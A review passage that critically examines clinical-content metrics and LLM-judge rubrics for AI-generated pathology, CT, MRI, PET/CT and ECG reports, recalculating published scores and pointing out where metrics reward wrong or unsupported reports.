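In *PathReportEval*, Singh, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) compared four pathology report generators: MI-Gen, HistGen, BiGen and SCOUT. They retrained all four on three datasets with the same code, and combined each with three image encoders, the networks that turn slide tiles into numbers. Of the datasets, TCGA has long reports that vary in style, HistAI has shorter reports that cover many tissues, and REG 2025 has short reports that follow a template.

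Besides BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, they used a clinical-content metric of their own, the Clinical Report Quality Score (CRQS). It first turns each report into a list of fields, such as diagnosis, tumour grade and depth of invasion. The list depends on the dataset. REG 2025 has 18 fields, and five of them count as key fields because errors there are most likely to affect the diagnosis or treatment. CRQS then combines four parts:

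| Part | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical fact coverage (CFC) | Share of the reference's fields that the generated report gets right | 0.3 |
| Key information recall (KIR) | The same share for key fields only | 0.4 |
| Hallucination rate (HR) | Share of the generated report's fields that the reference doesn't support | 0.2 |
| Clinical discordance score (CDS) | Share of conflicting values among the fields that both reports contain | 0.4 |

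The main text combines them as follows:

raw = 0.3 CFC + 0.4 KIR + 0.2 (1 − HR) + 0.4 (1 − CDS)

CRQS = raw / 0.7

The published scores can't come from this formula. It gives a perfect report a raw value of 1.3, but Singh and colleagues state that the maximum is 0.7. It also can't produce a negative score, but one of their examples scores −0.07.

The appendix contains a version that fits. It reproduces the prompt with which Singh and colleagues had a language model set up the scoring program, and there the two error rates are subtracted:

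raw = 0.3 CFC + 0.4 KIR − 0.2 HR − 0.4 CDS

This version has a maximum of 0.7. The paper describes CRQS as running from 0 to 1, but it can fall to about −0.86 (calculated). The two raw values always differ by exactly 0.6, so both versions rank systems in the same order, but a given score means something different in each. In the subtracted version, an empty report scores 0 if the program treats 0/0 as 0, and a report that contradicts the reference can score below 0.

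### CIN 2 reported as CIN 1

In one of the examples, a cervical biopsy, the reference diagnosis is CIN 2, but the generated report gives CIN 1. CIN (cervical intraepithelial neoplasia) is a growth of abnormal cells that can develop into cancer. CIN 1 usually clears up without treatment, while CIN 2 counts as high-grade and often leads to treatment.

METEOR is 0.43, not far below the REG 2025 average of about 0.55. Most of the words are probably right, since both texts describe the same kind of biopsy and a squamous intraepithelial lesion. CRQS is −0.0714. Singh and colleagues don't print its four parts for this case, but simple assumptions reproduce the score. Suppose the program finds four fields in both reports: organ, specimen type, diagnosis and grade of the abnormal cells.

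1. The organ and the specimen match, and the diagnosis and grade don't, so CFC is 2/4, or 0.5.
2. The diagnosis is the only key field of the four, and it is wrong, so KIR is 0.
3. The generated report has no field that the reference lacks, so HR is 0.
4. Two of the four shared fields conflict, so CDS is 0.5.
5. The raw value is 0.15 + 0 − 0 − 0.2 = −0.05, and dividing by 0.7 gives −0.0714.

Other combinations could give the same number. The formula in the main text would give the same four parts a score of 0.79, which would suggest a good report. Step 3 also follows the appendix, where HR covers only unsupported fields. The main text counts wrong values as hallucinations too, which would penalize the wrong diagnosis twice and lower the score to −0.21 (calculated).

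In the second example, METEOR is only 0.01 while CRQS is 0.91. The reference describes a benign lymph node, and the generated report diagnoses "reactive lymph node hyperplasia", which is also benign. The texts show that CRQS is closer to the truth in both examples. But Singh and colleagues chose them to illustrate a disagreement, so we can't tell from them how often CRQS is right when the two scores conflict. The second generated report also attributes the diagnosis partly to "immunophenotypic" features, which normally means protein stains. The HistAI list has no field for stain results, so CRQS doesn't measure whether anyone did those tests.

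### Small differences between the generators

Singh and colleagues conclude that CRQS detects substantial differences between models and encoders that text-overlap metrics miss. The table shows each generator's average over the three encoders.

| Dataset | Score | MI-Gen | HistGen | BiGen | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | BLEU-4 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| TCGA | METEOR | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.151 |
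| TCGA | CRQS | 0.186 | 0.178 | 0.188 | 0.193 |
| HistAI | BLEU-4 | 0.115 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.134 |
| HistAI | METEOR | 0.147 | 0.152 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| HistAI | CRQS | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.294 | 0.280 |
| REG 2025 | BLEU-4 | 0.746 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| REG 2025 | METEOR | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.546 | 0.555 |
| REG 2025 | CRQS | 0.689 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.704 |

The rankings do disagree. On HistAI and REG 2025, SCOUT has the highest BLEU-4 and METEOR, but BiGen has the highest CRQS. On TCGA it is the reverse. (The text of the paper names MI-Gen as the leader in BLEU-4 on TCGA, but the table has BiGen slightly ahead.)

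The best and worst generators are never more than 0.02 apart in CRQS, though, and BiGen leads SCOUT on REG 2025 by only 0.001. On average, changing the encoder affects CRQS about as much as changing the generator, but the effect can be larger for a single generator. SCOUT's CRQS on REG 2025 ranges from 0.678 to 0.737 depending on the encoder, and BiGen beats it with two of the three encoders. Singh and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor confidence intervals. If the scores of individual reports had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 741 test reports in REG 2025 would give each result a 95% margin of error of about ±0.02 (calculated), as large as the differences between generators.

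We can also test the claim that text overlap and clinical correctness are weakly related using the 12 results for each dataset, one for each combination of generator and encoder. Across those results, Spearman's correlation between METEOR and CRQS is 0.11 on TCGA, 0.10 on HistAI and 0.63 on REG 2025 (calculated). The two low values are weaker evidence for the claim than they may seem, because even two metrics that measured the same thing would correlate weakly if the systems were almost equally good and both metrics were noisy. A better test would include systems that clearly differ in quality, or compare the scores report by report.

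CRQS differs much more between datasets, from about 0.19 on TCGA to 0.70 on REG 2025. On TCGA, about half of the fields in the generated reports have no support in the reference, so the average report scores not far above the 0 given to an empty report. Some of the credit may also be easy to get, because the TCGA list has separate fields for malignancy, diagnosis, tumour type and invasion. Nearly all TCGA patients have cancer, so a program that always reported an invasive malignant tumour would get the malignancy and invasion fields right for most patients. Singh and colleagues did not test a fixed report like this.

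### What pathologists checked

Singh and colleagues call CRQS "pathologist-verified". A practising pathologist helped them design the fields, and they write that expert pathologists verified the fields extracted from reports, but they don't give the number of reports checked or the error rate. Nobody rated the quality of generated reports for comparison with CRQS. The verification therefore supports the choice of fields and perhaps their extraction, but not the ranking of systems or the weights, which, for example, penalise contradicting the reference twice as heavily as adding an unsupported finding.

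Singh and colleagues' choice of fields addresses one problem from the breast cancer tests, in which generators earned credit for guessing receptor results that the slide can't show. They favoured findings that a pathologist could see on the slide, and none of their three lists includes receptor status. The TCGA list still includes lymph-node involvement and margins, though not as key fields.

Experts did rate reports to test another pathology metric, HARE, which compares the entities and relations in two reports. In its own paper's tests, HARE correlated best with the expert ratings. Its Pearson correlation was 0.17 higher than that of the runner-up, GREEN, which was trained on chest X-ray data. Without a similar comparison between CRQS and expert ratings, we can't tell whether BiGen or SCOUT writes better reports.

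SCOUT comes from the same research group as the new metric, which could be a conflict of interest. The results show no obvious sign of one, since SCOUT ranks second on REG 2025 and third on HistAI under that metric.

### The REG 2025 challenge score

The organisers of REG 2025 took a different approach and combined both kinds of metric into one number. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*, describe the challenge, which had 10,494 slides of seven organs from five hospitals. Because the hospitals wrote their reports in different ways, pathologists rewrote them all to one template and left out anything that the images don't show. Twenty-four teams submitted reports, and the organisers ranked them with this score:

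score = 0.15 × (ROUGE-L + BLEU-4) + 0.4 × KEY + 0.3 × EMB

KEY is the number of clinical keywords the two reports share, divided by the number of distinct clinical keywords that appear in either. EMB is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two whole reports.

The nominal weights don't reflect each part's influence well, because EMB is close to 1 for most systems. In the second test phase, the winning team, ICGI, scored 0.847, and MI-Gen, which the organisers added for comparison, scored 0.706. Text overlap accounts for 41% of that difference, KEY for 52% and EMB for 7% (calculated).

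Lee and colleagues use a prostate biopsy example to show how the score treats different errors. The reference report gives the tumour volume (the share of the sample that the tumour occupies) as 5%.

| Error in the generated report | Score |
|---|---|
| Tumour volume of 80% instead of 5% | about 0.975 |
| Wrong Gleason score and grade group (how aggressive the cancer looks) | about 0.73 |
| "No tumor present" | 0.39 to 0.41 |

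Lee and colleagues point out that the score falls as the errors become more serious, which is true of these three. But a tumour volume 16 times too large lowers the score by only 0.025, even though doctors consider the extent of the tumour when deciding whether to treat a prostate cancer or watch it. The keyword part, KEY, evidently did not count the number. If one keyword had been wrong, KEY alone would have lowered the score by more than 0.025 unless each report had over 30 keywords (calculated), and these reports have only about 20 words. The planted size errors exposed the same weakness in radiology scores.

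Even with the cancer missed, the score is still about 0.4. If EMB was 0.9 for those reports, it contributed 0.27 of that score (calculated), only because both texts are short prostate biopsy reports.

The organisers acknowledge that keywords can't distinguish a bladder sample that includes muscle from one that doesn't. This matters because a pathologist can't rule out muscle invasion if the sample contains no muscle. The organisers added EMB partly because of this limitation, but they don't test whether EMB detects the difference, and embedding scores such as BERTScore often miss it.

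Two text-overlap metrics can also disagree. In the first test phase, the IMAGINE Lab team scored 0.75 on ROUGE-L but 0.09 on BLEU-4, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why. If its BLEU-4 had matched the winner's, the team would have finished second in the challenge instead of third (calculated).

Lee and colleagues support the score by citing a smaller challenge in 2024, in which the score's rankings agreed closely with pathologists' ratings, but they give no figure for the agreement. They also note that KEY and EMB follow the final ranking better than ROUGE and BLEU do, which is partly because KEY and EMB make up 70% of the score.

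### Conflicting results for MI-Gen and HistGen

The ranking of two generators can reverse even when the metric stays the same. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, MI-Gen scored 0.706 and HistGen 0.465 in the second phase. When Singh and colleagues retrained both on REG 2025 data, HistGen scored slightly higher on every metric, including CRQS.

The challenge entries suggest that the 0.24 gap between the two published models comes from the setup. One team built on HistGen and scored 0.790 in the second phase, while another built on MI-Gen and scored 0.776, both with newer image encoders. A gap of 0.24 can therefore almost disappear when other people train the models, and it is far larger than any difference between generators in PathReportEval.

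### Wrong organs and copied reports

In a dataset with seven organs, a system can also name the wrong organ, an error that a chest X-ray dataset doesn't allow. One of the top three systems described a lymphoma in the breast as a prostate lymphoma. This system chooses an organ first and then a diagnosis for that organ, so an early mistake carries through to the rest of the report. If the report had four fields and only the organ was wrong, CRQS would be 0.75 (calculated), because the organ isn't a key field. That score may be reasonable, since the laboratory knows where the sample came from and would notice the error immediately. A wrong grade scores much lower on CRQS and is much harder for the reader to notice.

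The systems also tended to be too definite. For example, they often reported atypical ductal hyperplasia, a borderline change in the breast, as ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer. The challenge results probably understate this problem because the organisers had removed cases that experts considered ambiguous. Removing those cases and poor-quality slides shrank the dataset by 15.4% in total.

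A template also makes it attractive to return another patient's report. *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (Halici, Cebeci and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge system that compares its draft with the training reports and returns the closest one instead if their similarity exceeds 0.85. Halici and colleagues intend this as a check against hallucinations, but it compares the draft only with other reports, not with the slide. Two prostate reports that differ only in tumour volume would probably pass the threshold, so the replacement could introduce a wrong number as easily as remove one. The team's entry was one of the three that gave a tumour volume of 80% and scored about 0.975, although we don't know whether the replacement step caused that error.

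### CT systems with high BLEU and few findings

On CT, the differences between systems are probably too large to be due to chance. In *Unleashing Video Language Models for Fine-grained HRCT Report Generation*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained several systems on CT-RATE and tested them on its 3,039 validation volumes. They included CT systems and two general models that can process video, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which received each scan as a video of its slices. They also developed AbSteering, a training method that teaches a model to list the abnormalities before it writes the report, and then to prefer a correct list over one in which a similar abnormality replaces the true one.

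Precision, recall and F1 in the table are pooled over the 18 CT-RATE findings. J, introduced with CRG, is recall minus the share of absent findings wrongly reported as present. It is calculated here with the label counts from the CRG paper.

| System | BLEU-4 | Precision | Recall | F1 | J (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT2Rep | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.04 |
| Reg2RG | 0.211 | 0.285 | 0.111 | 0.159 | 0.04 |
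| RadFM | 0.170 | 0.361 | 0.135 | 0.196 | 0.08 |
| CT-CHAT | 0.176 | 0.251 | 0.375 | 0.301 | 0.11 |
| M3D | 0.230 | 0.476 | 0.285 | 0.357 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.213 | 0.481 | 0.259 | 0.336 | 0.19 |
| InternVL3 | 0.221 | 0.536 | 0.380 | 0.445 | 0.30 |
| M3D with AbSteering | 0.231 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.432 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with AbSteering | 0.214 | 0.492 | 0.432 | 0.460 | 0.33 |
| InternVL3 with AbSteering | 0.236 | 0.579 | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.43 |

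CT2Rep has by far the highest BLEU-4 and the lowest F1. Its BLEU-4 is more than 50% higher than CT-CHAT's, but it reports only 10.5% of the findings, while CT-CHAT reports 37.5%. CT2Rep's row contains two small errors. Its F1 is listed as 0.141, but its precision and recall give 0.150, and two recall values that should be identical differ slightly. Neither error affects the comparison.

CT-CHAT has higher recall than CT2Rep but also raises many more false alarms, so it isn't necessarily the better system. For every 100 real findings, CT2Rep reports about 11 correctly and adds 29 false ones, while CT-CHAT reports about 37 correctly and adds 112 false ones (calculated). CT-CHAT's F1 of 0.30 is slightly below the 0.32 that a program would get by reporting all 18 findings in every patient. J, which takes false alarms into account, is still higher for CT-CHAT (0.11 versus 0.04), so CT-CHAT's reports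 contain more information about these 18 findings, but neither system scores far above an empty report. A radiologist might well prefer adding missing findings to a short draft over deleting three false findings for every correct one.

Across all ten systems, Spearman's correlation between BLEU-4 and F1 is 0.31, but without CT2Rep it is 0.80 (calculated), so BLEU-4 ranks the other nine in roughly the same order as F1. CT2Rep is the only one of the ten that doesn't use a large language model. It was trained to write only from reports like these, which probably helped it reproduce their stock phrases, whereas large language models also use phrasing from other text. BLEU can therefore be most misleading when used to compare different types of system.

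BLEU also responds weakly to improvements within one system. AbSteering raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-VL from 0.336 to 0.460, but its BLEU-4 only from 0.213 to 0.214.

These rankings also depend on who trained the models. Pooled F1, calculated from the counts in the CRG paper, is 0.22 for CT2Rep and 0.09 for RadFM, but Fang and colleagues found the opposite order. Both papers rank CT-CHAT above these two models on F1. CT2Rep scored higher than CT-CHAT on GREEN in the CRG paper, so clinical-content metrics don't all agree with label F1 either. Expert ratings don't resolve the disagreement, since BLEU's correlation with them ranged from 0.02 to 0.48 in the CT tests described earlier. All of Fang and colleagues' scans are of the chest, and the 18 labels cover little outside it, so this ranking can't be assumed to hold for abdominal or whole-body CT.

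### Side, region and finding in brain MRI

A single clinical-content score can also hide disagreement between its parts. *Brain3D* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives three separate F1 scores for brain MRI reports: side of the brain, region (such as the frontal lobe), and findings (such as swelling or dead tissue). The data are 369 scans of brain tumours and 99 of healthy brains, with a fifth of the scans kept for testing.

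They tested their own system, Brain3D, after each of its last two training stages. In the earlier stage, they trained only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, and in the later one they also adapted the language model. They compared Brain3D with MedGemma 1.5, a general medical model that received the scan as separate slices. CIDEr is a text-overlap metric that gives more weight to rarer word sequences.

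| System | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Side F1 | Region F1 | Finding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.526 | 0.461 | 0.413 |
| Brain3D, connection only | 0.099 | 0.504 | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.711 |
| Brain3D, final | 0.098 | 0.293 | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.951 |

Between the two stages, finding F1 rose from 0.711 to 0.951, while BLEU-4 stayed the same and CIDEr fell by 42%. Anyone choosing a version by CIDEr would keep the earlier one. Region F1 also improved clearly, but the gain in side F1 is well within the margin of error. The final system still gives the wrong side in about 15% of tumour cases, which the finding F1 of 0.951 doesn't reflect.

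The finding score may also be easy to raise, because the tumour reports follow a fixed pattern that covers location, swelling, dead tissue and pressure on the fluid-filled spaces. If most references mention all of these, a system that has learned the pattern can score well on findings without detecting them in the scan. One generated report describes dead tissue that "may be present" but gives no clear location for it. Barone and colleagues extracted findings with fixed rules, which could easily count that as correct. They didn't test how the same tumour report would score if used for every patient, which would show how much of the 0.951 comes from the pattern. Such a report would do worse on side and region, which vary from patient to patient.

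Brain3D also reported no tumours on healthy scans, but the test set contains only about 20 healthy scans. They come from a different collection than the tumour scans, so the system could have learned to tell the collections apart.

Ordinary hospital reports are harder to divide into three scores. In *ViBMR*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected routine Vietnamese-language brain MRI reports from 3,649 patients. They labelled the regions, sides and findings in each report, and the Fazekas grade, which describes the extent of white matter damage. A language model grouped expressions with the same meaning, a radiologist checked the groups, and a rule-based program assigned the labels.

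Many of these patients have several findings at once, such as an old stroke and a thickened sinus lining. Suppose the reference describes a stroke on the left and a sinus problem on the right, and the generated report swaps the sides. A score that compares the lists of sides, regions and findings separately would give this report full marks, because all three lists match. This matters less for Brain3D's tumour reports, because they mostly describe a single lesion. For routine scans, a score needs to check each finding together with its location.

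### Tracer uptake in PET/CT

PET/CT combines two scans, and a score designed for CT reports covers only one of them. The CT shows the shape and density of the organs. The PET shows where the body takes up an injected radioactive tracer, usually a form of glucose. Lymphoma usually takes up a lot of glucose, so a lymph node with active lymphoma can look normal on CT but show high uptake on PET. After treatment, another node may remain enlarged but take up very little, often because only scar tissue is left. A report can describe the size of both nodes correctly and still mislead the oncologist about which one needs treatment.

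Jiao, Shang and colleagues introduced PETRG-Score for lymphoma reports in *Vision-Language Models for Automated 3D PET/CT Report Generation* (2025). It distinguishes five levels of uptake in 24 parts of the body and scores the PET and CT statements separately. Location matters because the brain and bladder normally show high uptake. An earlier benchmark, PET2Rep, distinguishes four levels in 19 locations.

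Separate PET and CT scores show a weakness that a CT score alone would miss. Jiao and colleagues tested a general model, Qwen3-VL, on separate PET and CT slices. It scored 33.7 out of 100 for CT statements and 23.9 for PET statements. When only abnormal categories counted, the CT score fell to 28.4 and the PET score to 11.5. More than half of the PET score therefore depended on including the normal categories. The model did worst on abnormal uptake, and finding it is the main reason for doing a PET scan in lymphoma.

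Jiao and colleagues' own system, PETRG-3D, improves on existing methods by 31.49% on ROUGE-L and by 8.18% on the PET score across all categories. Some of the ROUGE-L gain may come from the prompt, which contains a sample normal report from the patient's own hospital. The breast cancer tests showed how much a hospital's usual format and phrases can add to text overlap. The sample could also raise the PET score, because it describes normal uptake throughout the body and most regions are normal in most patients. The PET score for abnormal categories alone is therefore a better test of whether the system can find lymphoma.

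## ECG reports checked against the recorded signal

An ECG report is usually a few stock phrases, such as "sinus rhythm, first-degree AV block, left axis deviation". Several of these phrases depend on rates, intervals and voltages that software can measure from the recording. If a report gives a long interval as the reason for a diagnosis, a program can check whether the interval is long without a reference report.

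### Testing the stated reasons

In *RAG-TRACE*, Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) built such a test and applied it to 1,083 patients from PTB-XL, a public collection of ten-second ECGs with expert-validated labels. A classifier first estimated the probability of each of five broad results: normal, heart attack, ST/T change (altered electrical recovery after each beat), conduction disturbance and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle). A language model then wrote the report, with instructions to claim only diagnoses rated at least 50% likely.

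In some runs the model also received three "criteria cards" from a library of 47, chosen by matching keywords. Eight cards contain these thresholds:

| Measurement | Threshold | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| QRS duration | At least 120 ms | Slow conduction through the lower chambers |
| PR interval | At least 200 ms | First-degree AV block (slow conduction from upper to lower chambers) |
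| QRS axis | −30° or lower | Left axis deviation |
| Sokolow–Lyon voltage | At least 3.5 mV | Left ventricular hypertrophy |
| Corrected QT interval | At least 450 ms (men) or 460 ms (women) | Slow electrical recovery |
| ST level in lead II | At least 0.1 mV below the baseline | Poor blood supply |
| Q-wave duration | At least 40 ms in certain leads | An earlier heart attack |
| Heart rate | At least 100 per minute | Tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) |

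Six more cards check that a threshold is not met. The other 33 have no numeric check and cover topics such as paper speed, blood potassium and heart wall thickness.

The test looks up a numeric check for each criterion that a report applies to the patient. It withdraws the criterion if there is no check, or if the value from Marquette 12SL, an ECG measurement program, doesn't meet the check's threshold. It doesn't change the diagnoses. A second program, Uni-G, provides separate measurements for judging these decisions.

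In an invented example, a cardiologist diagnoses left ventricular hypertrophy because of high voltages in the limb leads. The generated report reads, "Left ventricular hypertrophy. Sokolow–Lyon voltage is at least 3.5 mV." This voltage is the depth of the S wave in lead V1 plus the height of the R wave in lead V5 or V6. In this patient it is 1.2 + 1.9 = 3.1 mV, so the report gives a false reason for a correct diagnosis. Label F1 gives full credit for the diagnosis, but checking each sentence against the recorded signal shows that the second is wrong. At the next visit, a doctor who measures 3.1 mV may wrongly conclude that the voltage has fallen.

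The table adds three variations on the example.

| Diagnosis in the report | Stated reason | What the signal shows | Label F1 | Signal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy, correct | Voltage of at least 3.5 mV | 3.1 mV | Full credit | Withdraws the reason |
| Hypertrophy, correct | Thick heart wall | Nothing, since this takes an ultrasound scan | Full credit | Withdraws the reason |
| Hypertrophy, wrong | Voltage of at least 3.5 mV | 3.9 mV in a healthy young man | False positive | Accepts the reason |
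| Hypertrophy missed | None | 3.9 mV | False negative | Has nothing to test |

A report can therefore pass the signal test even if its diagnosis is wrong or missing. The wall thickness claim is like the receptor results in pathology reports, which a generator writes without data that could show them.

### Unsupported criteria and missed diagnoses

With keyword retrieval, 46.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's reports contained at least one criterion that was untestable or contradicted by 12SL. Nearly all of these criteria were untestable. Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, made a different kind of error much more often.

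| | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an unsupported criterion | 46.8% | 65.4% |
| Criteria without a numeric check | 639 | 880 |
| Criteria that 12SL contradicts | 8 | 211 |
| Of these, also rejected by Uni-G | 7 | 203 |
| Criteria that 12SL supports (calculated) | 318 | 331 |
| Share of testable criteria contradicted (calculated) | 2.5% | 39% |

The first row makes the two models look more alike than they are. When GPT-4.1-mini cited a measurable criterion, the signal almost always met it, whereas Qwen3-8B was wrong roughly 40% of the time. A single rate of "unsupported" criteria counts irrelevant remarks about paper speed together with false claims about the patient's heart.

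The rate also depends heavily on the library, and Irankhah and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built theirs increased exposure to these failures. In a fairer comparison, which kept the instructions and output format the same, the rate was 31.1% with cards and 17.4% without. When the library was limited to the 14 testable cards, the rate was 13.8% under the original instructions and 3.0% when the model also had to identify the card it was using. That last setting may make the model miss more hypertrophy, since the reports named it in only 54.6% of the patients who had it, compared with 77.2% in reports without cards. The prompts also differed, so the cards may not account for the whole drop.

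Measuring the signal again doesn't settle every case either. Of the 318 criteria that 12SL's measurements supported for GPT-4.1-mini, Uni-G's measurements supported only 268 (84%, calculated). Two programs can place the start or end of a wave a few milliseconds apart, which is enough to move a value across a threshold. Of 204 criteria that passed with both programs, only 27.5% matched a finding in the cardiologist's codes for that patient. Some of the others may rest on borderline values that a cardiologist wouldn't mention, and Irankhah and colleagues warn that meeting one threshold doesn't establish a diagnosis.

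The signal test doesn't count missed diagnoses, which were common. In a separate comparison, reports written without cards missed 312 diagnoses, or 23% of those in the expert labels, and reports written with the 14 testable cards missed 337. Many of these omissions probably start with the classifier, because the language model was told not to claim anything the classifier rated below 50%.

Counting diagnoses in the text also introduced errors. The first extraction method, a list of cue phrases, recognized only three of 15 ordinary diagnosis sentences in an audit. It found a diagnosis absent from the expert labels in 10.1% of the keyword-retrieval reports, while a better method found one in 23.0% of the same reports. Of the 11 extra missed cases of hypertrophy apparently caused by cards, six were counted because the report without cards had wrongly received credit for a statement about hypertension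 (high blood pressure).

### F1-ECGBERT

*ECG-LENS* (Das, Ahon and colleagues, 2026) presents a report generator and F1-ECGBERT, a metric for the clinical content of ECG reports. Four text classifiers label both the generated report and the reference, one each for broad diagnostic classes, narrower subclasses, rhythm, and form (features of the waves, such as ST elevation). An F1 score then measures how well the two sets of labels agree in each category.

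| System | Class | Subclass | Rhythm | Form | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEIT | 0.523 | 0.587 | 0.556 | 0.532 | 0.490 |
| HeartLLM | 0.659 | 0.669 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.539 |
| ECG-LENS | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.714 |

METEOR and the label scores rank these three systems in the same order, but HeartLLM and ECG-LENS differ widely on METEOR and hardly at all on the form score. Part of ECG-LENS's advantage may come from its design. Its prompt includes predicted diagnoses in the same four categories that the score measures, and Das and colleagues tuned the confidence thresholds for those predictions on metrics. Their abstract gives a gain of 11.5 points over the strongest competitor, but the table gives 10.9 for the broad classes.

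Das and colleagues say they validated F1-ECGBERT on an extensive set of example reports, and they give the details in a supplement. The main paper gives no figure for how well F1-ECGBERT agrees with cardiologists or how often the four classifiers misclassify a report.

Even with perfect classifiers, the score would ignore much of what a cardiologist reads. It doesn't compare measurements, so a PR interval of 210 ms and one of 310 ms can receive the same label. PTB-XL's subclasses combine all degrees of AV block, so if F1-ECGBERT uses them unchanged, the subclass score can't distinguish a first-degree block, which often needs no treatment, from a complete block, which may require a pacemaker. The reason given for a diagnosis doesn't count, so the invented hypertrophy report would get full marks.

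Das and colleagues had GPT-5.5 shorten the PTB-XL reports used to train ECG-LENS, and they list isolated voltage measurements among the details to remove. A cardiologist reviewed the shortened reports, but a generator trained on them will make fewer statements that software could test against the signal.

### Points for partly correct answers and good wording

Other ECG studies have an LLM judge score the report against a rubric, a list of criteria with points. In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own ECG model and others this way on 2,381 cases, with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as the judge. The judge gives each diagnosis 2 points if it is correct and supported, 1 if it is mostly correct and 0 if it is wrong or vague. The published diagnosis accuracy counts every score above 0 as correct, so it doesn't distinguish mostly correct diagnoses from those that are correct and supported.

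In one case, the judge gave six diagnoses 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points, which is 7 of 12 possible points, or 58%. The published rule counts partial credit as full credit, so the result becomes four correct out of six, or 67% (calculated). The result also depends on how the judge divides up the report. For another case, GPT-4o listed two items and gave them 2 and 1 points, while DeepSeek listed four and gave them 2, 0, 0 and 0. The same text has an accuracy of 100% with GPT-4o as the judge and 25% with DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues use such cases to argue that DeepSeek is the stricter judge, which seems right, but they kept the rule on partial credit.

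The rubric also has no entry for a diagnosis that the report leaves out. If the judge follows it literally, a report that correctly names only one of a patient's four problems scores 100%. LLM judges are weak at noticing omissions even when prompted to look for them, and this rubric barely prompts them to do so.

Three other scores in the rubric have no fixed maximum. A report earns a point for each ECG component it discusses correctly, and up to two points for each relevant finding and each important lead. The rubric includes a warning against rewarding the number of leads mentioned, but a longer report still has more chances to earn points. ECG-R1 was trained to follow a fixed protocol covering rhythm, conduction, chamber size, blood supply and electrolytes, so its reports earn many of these points.

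DeepSeek had also written 30,000 of ECG-R1's training examples, so it may give higher scores to text in its own style. Jin and colleagues repeated the grading with another model, GLM-5, which provides a partial check for this bias. ECG-R1 still had the highest diagnosis accuracy, but its advantage over GEM, an earlier ECG model, on components discussed shrank from 2.26 points (6.51 against 4.25) to 0.13 (4.18 against 4.05). GEM overtook ECG-R1 on evidence from the ECG leads (4.87 against 4.66).

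*HeartcareGPT* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to score reports on a 100-point rubric. Diagnosis gets 45 points, waveforms 15 and rhythm 15. The remaining 25 are for organization, terminology and similar qualities, including three for protecting the patient's privacy. Only 10 of the 100 points are for avoiding critical diagnostic errors. A report that lost only those 10 would score 90, which the rubric describes as ready for immediate clinical use.

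The results suggest that presentation can affect the GPT-4 score more than content does. On reports from ECG images, GPT-5 had a higher GPT-4 score than HeartcareGPT-7B (78.8 against 65.0) but a lower RadGraph F1 (6.3 against 27.2), both out of 100. RadGraph was built for radiology, so GPT-5's low F1 could partly reflect unfamiliar wording. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. On these, GPT-5 identified the rhythm from images in 34% of cases, against 85% for HeartcareGPT-7B, which had the advantage of training on questions of this type. Xie and colleagues caution that differences in the GPT-4 score often reflect style rather than clinical accuracy.

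### What cardiologists thought of the same systems

In the ECG-R1 study, four cardiologists rated reports for 100 cases on a scale of one to five. The table shows their average ratings alongside the DeepSeek judge's scores on the full test set.

| System | Judge: diagnosis accuracy (%) | Judge: components discussed | Judge: clinical fidelity (of 100) | Cardiologists: factual accuracy (of 5) | Cardiologists: overall satisfaction (of 5) |
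|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31.5 | 3.03 | 43.5 | 2.83 | 2.66 |
| PULSE | 66.1 | 1.90 | 40.5 | 3.97 | 3.90 |
| GEM | 74.7 | 4.25 | 62.9 | 3.89 | 3.84 |
| ECG-R1 | 80.3 | 6.51 | 84.2 | 4.34 | 4.38 |

The judge and the cardiologists both ranked ECG-R1 first, but they differed on PULSE, an ECG model that writes short reports. The judge scored PULSE below GPT-5.1 on clinical fidelity, which is meant to measure whether the analysis resembles a clinician's. The cardiologists rated PULSE more than a point higher than GPT-5.1 and about level with GEM. GLM-5 also scored GPT-5.1 above PULSE on fidelity, so the problem isn't specific to DeepSeek. Diagnosis accuracy is closer to the cardiologists' ratings, despite its generous scoring rule.

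Jin and colleagues don't calculate a correlation between the judge's scores and the cardiologists'. They also describe the review as covering only GEM and ECG-R1 but report results for all four systems, so the other two may not have been reviewed in the same way.

To evaluate HeartcareGPT, ten cardiologists chose the best answer or report from nine systems in 400 cases. They chose HeartcareGPT-3.8B's report 21% of the time, more often than any other system's. Random choice would give 11%. Xie and colleagues call this result consistent with the automatic metrics. It is consistent with ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1, but four general models had higher rubric scores than HeartcareGPT-3.8B on reports generated from signals.

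Das and colleagues had one cardiologist review a random sample of ECG-LENS reports. The cardiologist judged 67% fully correct and nearly all the others partly correct. These judgments are useful evidence about the generator, but the main paper doesn't compare them with F1-ECGBERT report by report. RAG-TRACE relies on PTB-XL's existing labels, and no clinician reviewed its generated reports.

### Day-long recordings

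A Holter monitor records an ECG for about a day, mainly to catch rhythm problems that come and go. A 24-hour recording is 8,640 times as long as a standard ten-second ECG and contains about 100,000 heartbeats (calculated at 70 beats per minute). Length is again a problem, here mostly the length of the signal.

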